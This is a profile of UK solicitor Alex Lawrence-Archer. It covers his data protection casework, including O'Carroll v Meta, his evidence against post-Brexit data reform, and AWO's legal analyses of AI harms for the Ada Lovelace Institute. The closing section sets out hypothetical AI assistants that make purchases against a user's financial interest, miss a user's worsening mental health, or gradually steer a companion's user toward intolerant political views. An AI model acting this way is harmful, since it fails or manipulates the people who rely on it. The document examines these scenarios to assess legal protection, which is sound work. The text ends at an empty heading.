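# Alex Lawrence-Archer: his work as a data rights solicitor and his views on AI and UK law

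## Career, the firm AWO and his main cases

Alex Lawrence-Archer is a UK solicitor who specialises in data protection, the law on how organisations may use information about people. He works at AWO, a law firm and consultancy in London, where he acts for people in disputes over their data and advises on the regulation of artificial intelligence. His views on AI law are influential in British policy debate mainly because of the evidence he gave to MPs in 2023 on a bill to change UK data protection law, and the legal analyses of AI harms he worked on at AWO for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI. He has also helped to run the government's advisory body on data and AI ethics.

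### From commercial litigation to data rights

The fullest public account of his career is his profile on the website of the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank. Early in his career he was a litigator at Linklaters, a large commercial law firm in the City of London. He also spent four years in international development in Kenya, Brussels and New York, working on strategy and evaluation for counter-extremism projects. During those years he did unpaid legal work for claimants in East African land rights cases.

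He came to data law from business. He became chief operating officer of Brolly, a London insurance start-up, in the year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Brolly's business model depended on data, and he had to make the company comply with the new rules. He was also its in-house lawyer, according to the text he supplied to Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers.

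He then became chief operating officer of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had set up to advise it on data and AI. He set its strategy and started a team to study what the public thinks about AI. His Chambers text also claims that he influenced "significant policy developments" in AI ethics, but it doesn't name any, and it is hard to judge from outside how much a chief operating officer contributed to a policy.

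Lawrence-Archer is a senior solicitor at AWO, according to Chambers' *About Alex Lawrence-Archer*. He is also a family court magistrate and a member of the legal panel of LawforChange, a fund for public interest legal action.

### AWO

AWO grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which the Guardian revealed that a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The philanthropic organisation Luminate began talks with AWO's future founders afterwards. According to Luminate's *Introducing a new data rights agency*, Luminate paid a consultant to develop the business model and then gave the firm a grant, and AWO worked "behind the scenes" for six months before its public launch. Luminate believed that litigation, regulation and codes of practice had produced a patchwork of data law that favoured those who could afford to fight over it. It already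 funded groups that chose cases for their campaigning value, whereas AWO would offer a service to anyone who thought they had a claim. AWO would also have a consultancy arm, and Luminate hoped the two services together could eventually fund themselves.

Campaigning cases still became a large part of the work. In the description it supplied for Chambers' *AWO*, the firm emphasises strategic litigation, meaning cases that aim to clarify or change the law for many people as well as help the claimant. Its examples include claims against Google, Meta and the gambling company SkyBet. The firm's clients include the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, the trade union UNISON and the Serpentine Gallery, which it advised on an AI art project. Another client is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which AWO advised on the risks of using machine learning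 to comply with the Online Safety Act.

Ravi Naik founded the firm and leads its legal work. He became known for the litigation against Cambridge Analytica, and the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, named him Human Rights Lawyer of the Year for 2018–19, according to Aspen Digital's *Ravi Naik*. Lucie Audibert, another of its lawyers, came from the campaign group Privacy International, where she secured ICO enforcement action against the government's GPS tagging of migrants, according to the profile she supplied to Chambers. At AWO she advises EU policymakers and international bodies on AI and surveillance.

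Lawrence-Archer has a good standing in the legal directories, though below Naik's. Chambers now lists him among its "Associates to watch" in data protection, and its editors describe him as "well regarded" for contentious work on behalf of claimants. In the 2025 edition he was unranked, while Naik was in Band 3 and AWO's data protection team in Band 5 (Band 1 is the highest). Legal 500's *AWO* quotes a description of him as "intellectually robust", and a client told Legal 500 that he was "a very solid pair of hands" in difficult public law cases. These directories rely heavily on what clients and referees tell their researchers, so they are fair evidence of his reputation but weak evidence of his results.

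### The law his cases rely on

Most of his cases depend on the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. It began as EU law, which Parliament kept after Brexit and has since amended. It applies to personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person, called the data subject. The data controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A Facebook user, for example, is a data subject, and Meta, Facebook's owner, is a controller. Meta must have a legal ground for using her data, such as her consent, and she has certain rights even if she has never read its terms.

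Disputes often begin with a subject access request, which obliges an organisation to give a person a copy of the data it holds about them. Most people could otherwise only guess what it holds. Lawrence-Archer has also worked for recipients of these requests, and in his Chambers text he mentions advising labour unions that had to answer complex ones.

O'Carroll v Meta, Lawrence-Archer's best-known case, depended on the difference between the weaker and stronger forms of the right to object. Under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, a person can tell a controller to stop certain uses of their data. The controller may generally continue if it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. If the purpose is direct marketing, however, the controller must stop whatever its reasons, and must also stop any profiling (the automated analysis of someone's data to work out their interests or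 behaviour) that it does for the marketing. The meaning of "direct marketing" therefore matters a great deal to a company that depends on personalised advertising.

### O'Carroll v Meta

Tanya O'Carroll is a human rights campaigner who had worked on technology policy for years, including as a director of Amnesty Tech, Amnesty International's technology programme. She had been on Facebook for about two decades. In 2017, when she was pregnant but had not yet told people in her private life, her feed began to fill with ads about babies and motherhood. "I just found it unnerving," she said in the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*. She wanted to stay on Facebook, where she had her family, her friends and "entire chapters" of her life, but she wanted the company to stop using her data to choose ads for her.

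She sued in the High Court in November 2022. AWO instructed the barrister Gerry Facenna KC to lead the case in court, and Luminate, which had helped to set up the firm, supported the claim (Monckton Chambers, *Gerry Facenna KC leading on claim against Facebook over ‘surveillance advertising’*, 2022). Lawrence-Archer was one of several AWO solicitors who acted in the case, and its legal argument was the work of the whole team.

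The Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements the UK GDPR, defines direct marketing as advertising or marketing material, communicated by any means, that is "directed to particular individuals". O'Carroll argued that the advertisements in her Facebook feed met this definition because Facebook selected them by profiling her. On this argument, her right to object was absolute, and Meta had to stop both the advertisements and the profiling behind them without weighing its commercial interests against her interests.

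Meta filed its defence in June 2023. It denied that targeted advertising was direct marketing, according to LexisNexis' *High Court challenge contends Meta’s personalised ads are direct marketing* (2023). Meta said advertisers on its platform could target only groups of 100 people or more, not individuals.

That answer has some merit. A leaflet delivered to every house on a street is not directed to anyone in particular, and the statutory definition needs a line somewhere between that leaflet and a letter addressed to a named person. But marketing sent to a mailing list is still directed to particular people, even if the list is long, and a minimum audience size limits only what the advertiser can ask for. Facebook still uses what it knows about each person in the audience to decide who sees an advertisement, and O'Carroll objected to this use of data.

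The ICO intervened in the case to assist the court and sided with O'Carroll, publishing its reasoning in *O’Carroll v Meta*. It argued that the UK GDPR is neutral between technologies and so covers online advertising as it covers any other use of personal data. A separate set of rules, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, has marketing provisions that cover some kinds of electronic marketing but not online advertising. The ICO argued that this did not mean lawmakers had intended to leave online advertising alone, because the two regimes exist to complement each other and a gap in one does not limit the other. Applying the statutory definition of direct marketing to both sides' written evidence, it concluded that Meta was processing O'Carroll's data for that purpose and that she had an absolute right to object. It also stated that its submissions were not a formal finding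 that Meta had broken the law.

The parties settled on 21 March 2025, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up* (2025), a few days before the trial was due to start, so the court never decided the case. In the agreed statement, which the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs quotes in *O’Carroll v Meta*, Meta undertakes not to show O'Carroll direct marketing advertisements on Facebook, process her data for direct marketing, or profile her for that purpose. Naik told the Law Gazette that O'Carroll "effectively got everything she claimed for".

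Meta undertook to stop direct marketing to O'Carroll, but it continued to deny that the right to object covers its targeted advertising, which left the central question unresolved. Meta's denial made no practical difference to O'Carroll, who told the BBC that she had been able to turn off all the targeted advertisements on Facebook, but it could matter a great deal to the next person who objects.

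A settlement is a contract that binds only the parties to it. Only a judgment could have created a precedent, a ruling on a point of law that later courts must follow or at least take into account. Several accounts blurred this distinction. Inforrm wrote that the case had "set a precedent", and the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group wrote in *Meta fails to respect data rights with consent or pay scheme* that it had "clarified" the right of all users to opt out. O'Carroll's lawyers were more careful. Naik said outright that there was no legal precedent. Lawrence-Archer, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Meta settles lawsuit over surveillance business model*, acknowledged that the last-minute settlement had left the legal issues without a ruling. He emphasised the ICO's "rare intervention", which he said was consistent with O'Carroll's argument.

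Naik argued that the regulator's support matters to other users partly because of money. A claimant who loses in the High Court can face the other side's costs, and he said the low point of his career was telling people with good cases that those costs could ruin them. A complaint to the ICO is free, and given the ICO's public comments, he thought it reasonable to assume that it would uphold one against Meta. AWO went a little further and told Computer Weekly that the ICO had indicated it "would back them up" if other people used the right. The ICO's public wording was more cautious, giving a clear view of the law without committing the regulator to a particular outcome. In its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025), a spokesperson repeated that online targeted advertising should count as direct marketing, said that people could complain if an organisation ignored their objection, and promised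 to "continue to engage with Meta".

AWO helped the Good Law Project, a campaign group that uses litigation, build a tool that automatically sent objections to Meta's data protection officer. Open Rights Group reported that thousands of users had asked Meta to stop using their data for targeted advertising, and called the company's response "unsatisfactory". Just after the settlement, Information Rights and Wrongs had taken the hopeful view that Meta would now comply with any objection of this kind. Open Rights Group's account does not fit that view, though the group is a critic of Meta and gave no breakdown of the replies.

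Six months later, on 26 September 2025, Meta announced that adults in the UK could pay to use Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. According to Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025), the subscription costs £2.99 a month on the web, plus £2 for each additional linked account, or £3.99 through Apple and Android apps, plus £3 for each additional linked account. Someone with linked accounts on both services therefore pays £4.99 a month on the web. Users who don't subscribe still see personalised advertisements, which they can adjust with the same settings as before.

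Regulators call this model "consent or pay", and the ICO welcomed it. Until then Meta had made targeted advertising part of the standard terms of its services, a practice that the ICO (2025) described on the same day as "not in line with UK law". In the ICO's view, the new model gives users a choice. The ICO had also helped to bring down the starting price, which Meta cut during their discussions to nearly half of what EU users pay. The ICO said it would monitor the roll-out to see whether people could consent freely.

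There is little evidence that the lawsuit caused this change. Meta attributed the subscription to recent ICO guidance, which PPC Land's *Meta launches £2.99 subscription for ad-free Facebook and Instagram in UK* (2025) dates to January 2025, two months before the settlement. The regulator and the company had been discussing the idea even before that. The ICO (2024) said in August of that year that it was examining how UK law would apply to an ad-free subscription from Meta, which was already selling one in the EU. The case may have added pressure, since a trial was approaching during the talks, but a subscription was coming anyway.

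O'Carroll had sued for a right to refuse, not for a subscription, and the terms she made public mention no fee. Meta argued throughout that "no business can be mandated to give away its services for free". The right to object is a right to stop the use of one's data for marketing. Meta's argument would be strong if it were a right to Facebook without advertising, but Meta could still show an objector advertisements chosen without that data. Open Rights Group asked for advertising of this kind when it criticised the new model, and said that the ICO should not endorse schemes that "penalise people who want to exercise their data protection rights".

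Such advertisements would presumably earn Meta less, though it is not clear how much less. Meta says that each pound spent on its advertisements brings UK businesses £3.82 in revenue on average, but it gives no comparable figure for advertising that uses no personal data. Neither Meta nor the ICO mentioned the right to object when they announced the change. A judgment in O'Carroll's case might have helped to clarify how an objection under Article 21 fits with a consent-or-pay model.

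### Other casework

Lawrence-Archer's profiles seldom name the clients in the rest of his work. According to Chambers, he has challenged government surveillance of online speech and infringements of gig workers' data rights. Legal 500 also highlights his work on online speech, along with his advice on reforms to UK information and AI law. He lists facial recognition and the use of personal data in the NHS among his areas of expertise, and he has written a practice note for lawyers on transparency about AI in the public sector.

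For several of these subjects, the public record names AWO but not the individual solicitor. The firm has acted for Big Brother Watch, people affected by facial recognition, and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps gig workers obtain and use their data. It also brought a judicial review for the patient group Just Treatment and several individuals, challenging in court the lawfulness of NHS England's policy on the National Data Opt-Out. The opt-out lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential health information for research and planning. Legal 500 lists that case in the same entry as the client's praise for Lawrence-Archer, but does not name him as the solicitor who ran it.

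Lawrence-Archer writes in his Chambers text that he has also advised "a major internet browser provider", in addition to his work for claimants and unions. The advice was on new products for advertising attribution, which means working out which advertisement led to a sale. Elsewhere AWO describes its work for a browser company in this field as privacy-preserving. This is commercial advice to the industry whose methods O'Carroll was fighting, though it concerns ways of measuring advertising that use less personal data.

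In October 2025 the Guardian also quoted Lawrence-Archer in its coverage of AI "actors" such as Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated performer. In the line that AWO (2025) reposted, he called for society to keep valuing the "human creativity, connection and performance of actors", but did not comment on existing law.

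## Criticism of data protection reform, 2023 to 2025

On 10 May 2023, Lawrence-Archer gave evidence to the House of Commons committee examining the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, the Conservative government's plan to amend the UK GDPR after Brexit. The bill would have rewritten parts of the law that O'Carroll was relying on in her claim against Meta, which filed its defence a month later. Lawrence-Archer was the last of 23 witnesses that day and had about a quarter of an hour, according to the Hansard transcript, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023).

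He told the committee that Reset, an organisation that works on the regulation of digital markets, had instructed AWO to help with its written evidence. Reset's submission (2023) discusses many of the same issues in more detail, but the views in it are Reset's. In March 2024, when the Bill had reached the House of Lords, the Social Market Foundation published his own written criticism in a briefing by Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2024), *The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*.

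### The case for the Bill

Julia Lopez, the minister who opened the main Commons debate on the Bill, wanted to replace "an inflexible, one-size-fits-all regime" with one based on risk, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The second reading of the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2)* (2023). The government hoped to cut the cost of compliance and make the law clearer. It also wanted to keep the EU's "adequacy decision", which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK because the EU considers British protection equivalent to its own.

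John Edwards, the Information Commissioner and head of the ICO, supported the Bill. As the first witness that morning, he said he saw no realistic prospect that the EU would withdraw its decision (Hansard, 2023). The ICO had worked with officials on the Bill from the start, and he said it had won "quite significant changes" to the text. He therefore knew the Bill well, but he was also defending a text he had helped negotiate.

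Lawrence-Archer agreed with the government that the GDPR burdens businesses of all sizes, and he suggested more than once that the reforms' damage to people's rights might be inadvertent. But he thought the savings would be "relatively modest" and that many firms would never see them. A company with customers in Europe would have to run two compliance systems or keep to the EU's rules. He thought the largest companies would gain most because they can divide their users by country and treat each group differently.

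### Data that might be re-identified

The UK GDPR protects only personal data, so narrowing the definition of that term removes every right over the data it excludes. The Bill would have covered data only where someone was likely to identify an individual from it.

His example was a pseudonymised dataset, in which codes replace names. The data doesn't identify anyone by itself, but a hacker who combined it with other information might work out who the people are. If such a hack is possible but unlikely, identification is unlikely too, so the data falls outside the law and the organisation holding it has no duty under the UK GDPR to keep it secure. Lawrence-Archer and Naik called this paradoxical. A breach is often unlikely only because someone is guarding the data, and the Bill would have removed the obligation to do so.

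He was less worried that companies would use the new definition to take large parts of their work outside the law's scope. He expected some to try "quite bad-faith arguments" but doubted they would succeed.

Jonathan Sellors of UK Biobank, which gives researchers access to de-identified health data from 500,000 people, told the same committee that the Bill's approach was "quite measured". He said that it is hard to call any dataset completely de-identified, and that some re-identification would take millions of pounds' worth of police work. He conceded that a postcode, age and gender can be enough to identify someone. The two men were concerned with different risks. A test of likelihood works well when re-identification is expensive and improbable, as in Sellors's example, but it leaves out cases where re-identification is improbable but would do serious harm. Large organisations hold many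 datasets that carry this second risk.

### Two disputes instead of one

An organisation can refuse a subject access request, or charge for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Bill would have changed the test to "vexatious or excessive" and added a list of factors to consider, including the nature of the request and the relationship between the requester and the organisation. Lawrence-Archer said a company looking for a reason to refuse would find "lots of hooks" in the list. Such a company might sincerely believe it was entitled to withhold the data.

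He feared that people would have to go through two disputes instead of one. An employee who suspects that her employer is monitoring her unlawfully needs copies of her data to find out. If the employer refuses her request as vexatious, she has to complain to the regulator, and perhaps go to court, to get the data before she can challenge the monitoring itself.

He estimated that even a basic breach could already take up to 10 or 12 months to resolve. Reset put the figure at 20 months or longer under the Bill. He and Naik repeated that figure in 2024, adding that an employee might have left the job by then. The estimate assumes a refusal followed by two full complaints, and neither document includes an estimate of how many requests would end that way.

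Edwards was confident that the ICO could apply the new test because "vexatious" had "a considerable provenance and jurisprudence" and he had worked with the term as New Zealand's privacy commissioner. Reset saw the case law as part of the problem, because the word comes from freedom of information law, where the courts ask whether a request has a reasonable foundation and some value to the requester or the public. Companies might therefore start asking people why they wanted their own data, which the UK GDPR does not allow.

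However, businesses had a real grievance about access requests. Vivienne Artz, who chaired a financial services committee on data, told MPs that people were using them as "a pre-litigation investigative tool on the cheap". For a claimant's solicitor such as Lawrence-Archer, they are an ordinary way to find out whether a client has a case. His firm had a professional interest in keeping the old test, but people who could not afford a more expensive investigation also had an interest in keeping it.

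### Who gains from a wider definition of research

The UK GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research. For example, researchers can keep data for longer and, in some cases, refuse to erase it. The Bill defined scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not.

Lawrence-Archer called the aim of helping academic research "really laudable", but he argued that the Bill misjudged what was holding researchers back. He said that academics often cannot get the data they need, and that a wider definition does not give them access to it. In his view, the change helps a company like Google, which already has plenty of data, to do more with it and tell its users less. He contrasted the Bill with Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data.

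Witnesses who already had data to work with were much happier with the definition. Sellors called it "a thoroughly useful clarification", and Tom Schumacher of the medical device maker Medtronic welcomed the explicit inclusion of private companies. He described repeated discussions between hospitals and his company about whether videos of operations could be used to develop AI for surgeons. His account is good evidence that the old wording caused delay, but it doesn't answer Lawrence-Archer's point about access. Medtronic was dealing with hospitals that were unsure of the law, whereas a social media company may understand the law and still prefer not to share its data.

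### Recognised legitimate interests and the neighbour's camera

The legal ground of legitimate interests lets a controller use personal data for its own purposes, provided that it weighs them against the interests of the data subjects. The Bill listed some examples of legitimate interests, which did not trouble Lawrence-Archer because the GDPR's explanatory preamble already contained them. It also created a separate ground, recognised legitimate interests, which would let a controller use data for listed purposes, such as preventing crime, without weighing anyone else's interests. He called this "a radical departure", and pointed out that "your neighbour or local corner shop" could rely on it as well as the police.

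He illustrated the change with recent cases about home CCTV. A camera that a householder puts up to detect crime might also film the neighbours' garden and front windows. Under the rules of the time, even though the filming was necessary for a legitimate purpose, the neighbours could argue that their interest in not being filmed at home outweighed the householder's interest. Lawrence-Archer said this was an important argument for finding the filming unlawful. Under the Bill, the householder would only have to show that the filming was necessary, and the neighbours' interests would no longer be considered.

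"I do not want to overstate the case," he told the committee, stressing that the processing would still have to be necessary and "to make sense". How far that requirement protects people depends largely on how strictly a court reads "necessary". If the householder could protect the house just as well by turning the camera a few degrees, filming the neighbours' windows is arguably not necessary. His example is strongest where no better angle exists, because then only the weighing of interests could have protected the neighbours.

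The government proposed the change because some controllers had complained about the time and effort of recording these assessments, according to the consultation response that Reset quotes. Reset replied with the example of a food delivery company that tracks its workers' locations mainly to manage their performance. The company could say that it was also looking for fraud, and use the crime ground to justify the tracking.

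Edwards had been relaxed about this part of the Bill as well. In Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2023), he says there is an argument that businesses could do nothing under it "that they cannot do now", and that the benefit was in removing doubt. The ICO could still investigate a company that claimed a legitimate interest. But his example was keeping a computer system secure, which the law eventually listed as an ordinary legitimate interest, for which the weighing is still required. His answer therefore did not address the objection to the new ground. When an MP asked Lawrence-Archer whether it had reassured him, he replied by explaining the difference between the new ground and an ordinary legitimate interest.

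### What became law

The 2023 Bill never became an Act because it was still before the Lords when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. The new Labour government then introduced its own bill. This became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025, according to the government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Most of its main data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

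The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* omits two of the changes that Lawrence-Archer had criticised. Its definitions deal with research and consent and do not change the meaning of personal data, so his pseudonymised dataset keeps whatever protection it had before. The Act also omits the "vexatious" test for data subjects' requests and the list of factors that went with it. Many others had opposed these changes, and a different government wrote the new bill, so their removal is weak evidence of his influence.

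In 2024, Lawrence-Archer and Naik objected to a late amendment limiting how hard an organisation must search for someone's data in response to an access request, because the organisation might claim that its own systems were too complex. The Data (Use and Access) Act includes a similar rule, under which organisations need only make "reasonable and proportionate" searches. Mondaq's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* notes that this rule applied as soon as the Act passed and was backdated to 1 January 2024. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also needed a procedure for handling complaints about data, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026).

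The wide definition of research became law on 5 February 2026 with its central phrase unchanged. Public health studies count as research only if they are in the public interest, but the Act sets no such condition for commercial research in general.

Recognised legitimate interests came into force on the same day, in a shorter form. "Democratic engagement", which Lawrence-Archer and Naik had feared would help political candidates to profile and target voters, is not on the list in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Five purposes remain:

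- disclosing data to someone who needs it for a public task
- national security, public security and defence
- responding to emergencies
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime, and catching or prosecuting offenders
- safeguarding vulnerable people

For the first of these, the request only has to state that the other person needs the data for such a task. Reset had criticised similar wording elsewhere in the 2023 Bill because the statement did not have to be true. Ministers can add purposes to the list with Parliament's approval, but only to safeguard certain public objectives and after considering data subjects' interests.

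*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, describes the new ground as "much more limited in scope" than ordinary legitimate interests. It does cover a narrower range of purposes, but Lawrence-Archer objected to what happens within that range, and the crime purpose covers the householder's camera he described.

Lawrence-Archer's example left out one protection for the neighbours. The Act lets people object to processing based on recognised legitimate interests, as the 2023 Bill would have done. An objection would bring back the weighing he wanted to keep, but only once the camera is running and the neighbours know about it.

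### Automated decisions

The Act also changed the rules on automated decision-making, which Lawrence-Archer did not discuss in his evidence. Except in limited circumstances, Article 22 of the UK GDPR had given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, such as software refusing a loan. Several other witnesses criticised the 2023 Bill for weakening this right. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the Bill turned "a sort of prohibition with exceptions" into permission with safeguards. Laura Irvine of the Law Society of Scotland made a similar objection and was particularly concerned about decisions on benefits.

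Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a charity that helps people challenge unfair decisions by public bodies, pointed to Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system wrongly accused people of benefit fraud in more than 500,000 decisions. She said Australians were now asking whether they needed a rule like Article 22. The case shows how far an error can spread when nobody checks the results, though effective safeguards might also have caught it.

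The Labour government kept the more permissive approach. Its Act replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which allow most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The Public Law Project said in its evidence on the later bill that the old right would survive only for decisions using "special category" data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. The new rules apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026.

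A decision counts as automated only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an organisation may avoid the rules by having an employee review the result. Edwards had told MPs that his office would need to issue guidance on how closely the employee must look. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the ICO began consulting on that guidance on 31 March 2026, almost two months after the rules took effect.

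## The case that UK law leaves people exposed to AI harms

AWO has twice analysed how well existing law protects people from AI, both times for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The 2023 analysis covered organisations that use AI to make decisions about people or to advise them, while the 2025 one covered AI assistants that people choose to use themselves. The Institute credits the 2023 work to AWO as a firm, and Lawrence-Archer spoke about it in public. AWO named him and Lucie Audibert as the lawyers who did the 2025 analysis. The Institute wrote the reports based on both analyses and drew its own policy conclusions.

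### Three scenarios from 2023

In a March 2023 white paper, the government proposed to regulate AI without a new AI law. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and get a remedy for harm already suffered. At first, regulators would have no legal duty to take these principles into account. People's protection would therefore depend on existing laws and regulators, which the Institute asked AWO to examine.

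The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) describes the three scenarios that AWO considered:

- an employer uses AI to manage shifts
- a lender uses AI to analyse biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, as part of a mortgage application
- the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a chatbot to advise people applying for benefits

The chatbot runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that companies use to build many products. AWO assumed that the white paper's proposals were in force and that Parliament had passed the 2023 data protection bill.

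For each scenario AWO asked five questions and rated the protection it found.

| Question | Shift management | Mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal requirements to consider in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover the harm and prove it? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
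| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage applicant has the best protection. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has strong powers and oversees a single sector, and the Financial Ombudsman can settle her complaint free of charge. But even with her rights under the UK GDPR, she would struggle to find out that the software had marked her down because of her face or voice, so she might not know she had a complaint to take to the ombudsman.

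The worker is in a weaker position. The UK GDPR and the Equality Act place some duties on her employer, but they don't address all the harms or stop the employer from using the software. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforce these laws across the whole economy. AWO thought it unrealistic to expect them to protect people reliably, because they lacked powers, resources and information, and "have not always made full use of the powers they have". The worker could go to an employment tribunal if the software discriminated against her, and in some cases if she lost her job, but not simply because it made her working conditions worse. For a breach of the UK GDPR, she would have to bring a civil claim, which AWO considered impractical.

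The benefits applicant has little protection in advance. The UK GDPR probably doesn't rule out the chatbot, and the guidance on public bodies' use of AI is not binding. If something goes wrong, she can appeal against a decision on her benefits or use the DWP's voluntary compensation scheme for maladministration, and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. AWO rated these routes practical, although the scheme may not cover all her losses. But if the chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, in which case she has no decision to appeal against.

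The Institute concluded that weak enforcement "frequently" leaves people dependent on the courts, which are slow and expensive. Of AWO's three scenarios, only the worker's directly supports this, because the people in the other two have a free route to redress. Weaknesses in preventing and proving harm appear in more of the ratings.

### Four conditions for protection

Lawrence-Archer explained the reasoning behind the analysis when the Institute's report came out, saying in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that protecting ordinary people from "online harms" takes regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and "realistic avenues" for enforcing those rights. "Online harms" is broader than AI, but the four conditions closely match AWO's questions.

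Without regulation, a regulator has no rule to enforce and a claimant has no breach to complain about, which is close to the benefits applicant's position. If there are rules but no strong regulator, as with the shift software, protection depends on the organisation's goodwill or on legal action by the people it harms. Without a right to redress, the worker who lost income gets nothing even if a regulator fines the company. Having that right gives her little in practice if enforcing it costs more than the claim is worth. Even O'Carroll, who had backing, waited more than two years for a settlement.

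The four conditions can partly make up for one another. For example, a free ombudsman matters less if a regulator prevents most of the harm. But none of them helps someone much if she never learns that AI has harmed her. AWO treated this as a separate question, whereas Lawrence-Archer's list covers it only if "realistic avenues" include access to evidence.

He said the analysis showed "significant gaps", which meant AI harms "may not be sufficiently prevented or addressed".

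### What the Institute recommended

The Institute made 18 recommendations, drawing on AWO's analysis along with its own research, workshops and a public survey. It wanted the government to rethink the parts of the data protection bill that weakened safeguards, to review the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and to create new rights where the review found them necessary. It also asked for regulators to be given much more money and a legal duty to take account of the AI principles.

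The Institute's proposal for an AI ombudsman follows most clearly from AWO's findings. The ombudsman would give people in sectors with no complaints scheme something like the free service that already protects the mortgage applicant. It would take up individual complaints and show the government what kinds of harm people were suffering. The Institute suggested a pilot, which it thought would cost relatively little.

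Another recommendation was to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute feared that developers would use contracts to pass the risk to smaller businesses and members of the public, who are usually less able to fix a faulty model. Changing liability law could give developers a stronger reason to prevent harm.

The government defended its approach as "proportionate and adaptable". In Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI 'light touch' will cause weighty issues*, a spokesman said that under the bill people would still receive information about automated decisions and could challenge them. This would help with AWO's question about evidence, but only for decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

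### Advanced AI Assistants

The Institute published *The Regulation of Delegation*, the report based on Lawrence-Archer and Audibert's analysis, in early December 2025. It is about what the Institute calls Advanced AI Assistants. According to Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*, the definition covers apps or integrations that run on foundation models, hold fluent conversations, can adapt closely to the user and take on a human-like role. An app that acts as a user's therapist or personal assistant would qualify, but a customer service bot that recites a returns policy would not.

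Julia Smakman, one of the two people who commissioned the analysis, sets out its four scenarios in Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*:

- A mental wellbeing assistant seems emotionally attuned to its user but misses signs that she is getting worse, and does not direct her to professional help.
- A personal assistant manages someone's purchases and investments, and makes choices that are not in his financial interest.
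- A legal advice assistant linked to a legal centre helps people on legal aid with housing or benefits claims, and gives them wrong advice.
- An AI companion discusses politics with its user and gradually reinforces one ideology, until the user's views become more intolerant.

In a passage Wiggin quotes, the report concludes that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection" against the harms that AI assistants are likely to cause. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes a stronger phrase, "no meaningful protection". The milder wording fits the analysis better, because several bodies of law apply to assistants, though none seems to give harmed users a reliable route from complaint to remedy.

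### Why existing law fits assistants badly

The UK has no general AI statute, so protection comes from laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. Some, such as consumer law and the UK GDPR, apply across the economy. Others cover only one profession or industry, and these are often stronger but apply only if a service meets a legal threshold. For example, a business generally needs the FCA's authorisation to advise people on particular investments, and its customers can then usually take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman. If an AI assistant's guidance falls just short of regulated advice, its user may have none of that protection, even if they lose as much money as someone who received regulated advice.

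He also has to notice the loss. People use such an assistant so they don't have to check every purchase, and Smakman argues that they may stop looking critically at its choices. The law may expect a claimant to have taken opportunities to limit the damage, so relying on the assistant could weaken his case.

In the legal advice scenario, the difficulty is deciding the standard of care, which is the level of care that negligence law expects of a person or business in a given role. A solicitor who invents a precedent plainly falls below that standard, but Smakman says it is unclear whether a developer does so by failing to stop an AI assistant from inventing one. Published standards offer little help so far. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, reported that a review of 234 documents from eight jurisdictions found almost no standards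 for consumer AI legal tools. There is also a reason not to set the standard too high. According to the same research, about 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem get no professional help, so for many people the alternative to an imperfect assistant is no advice at all.

The political companion causes a harm that the law barely recognises. The UK GDPR gives extra protection to data about political opinions, which limits what the company can do with the user's remarks. It doesn't let him bring a claim over the change in his opinions, and it would be hard to say what he had lost, since friends and newspapers change people's minds too. Smakman answers that a company can now change many people's minds at once, in private conversations adapted to each of them, while it has something to sell.

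The Institute's Michael Birtwistle made a related argument to MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights a month before the report came out. In the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), he says that society controls many risks by licensing people such as doctors, teachers and drivers, and by giving them reasons to look after those they serve, but that software can take on these roles without the licence or the professional duties.

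### The wellbeing assistant, law by law

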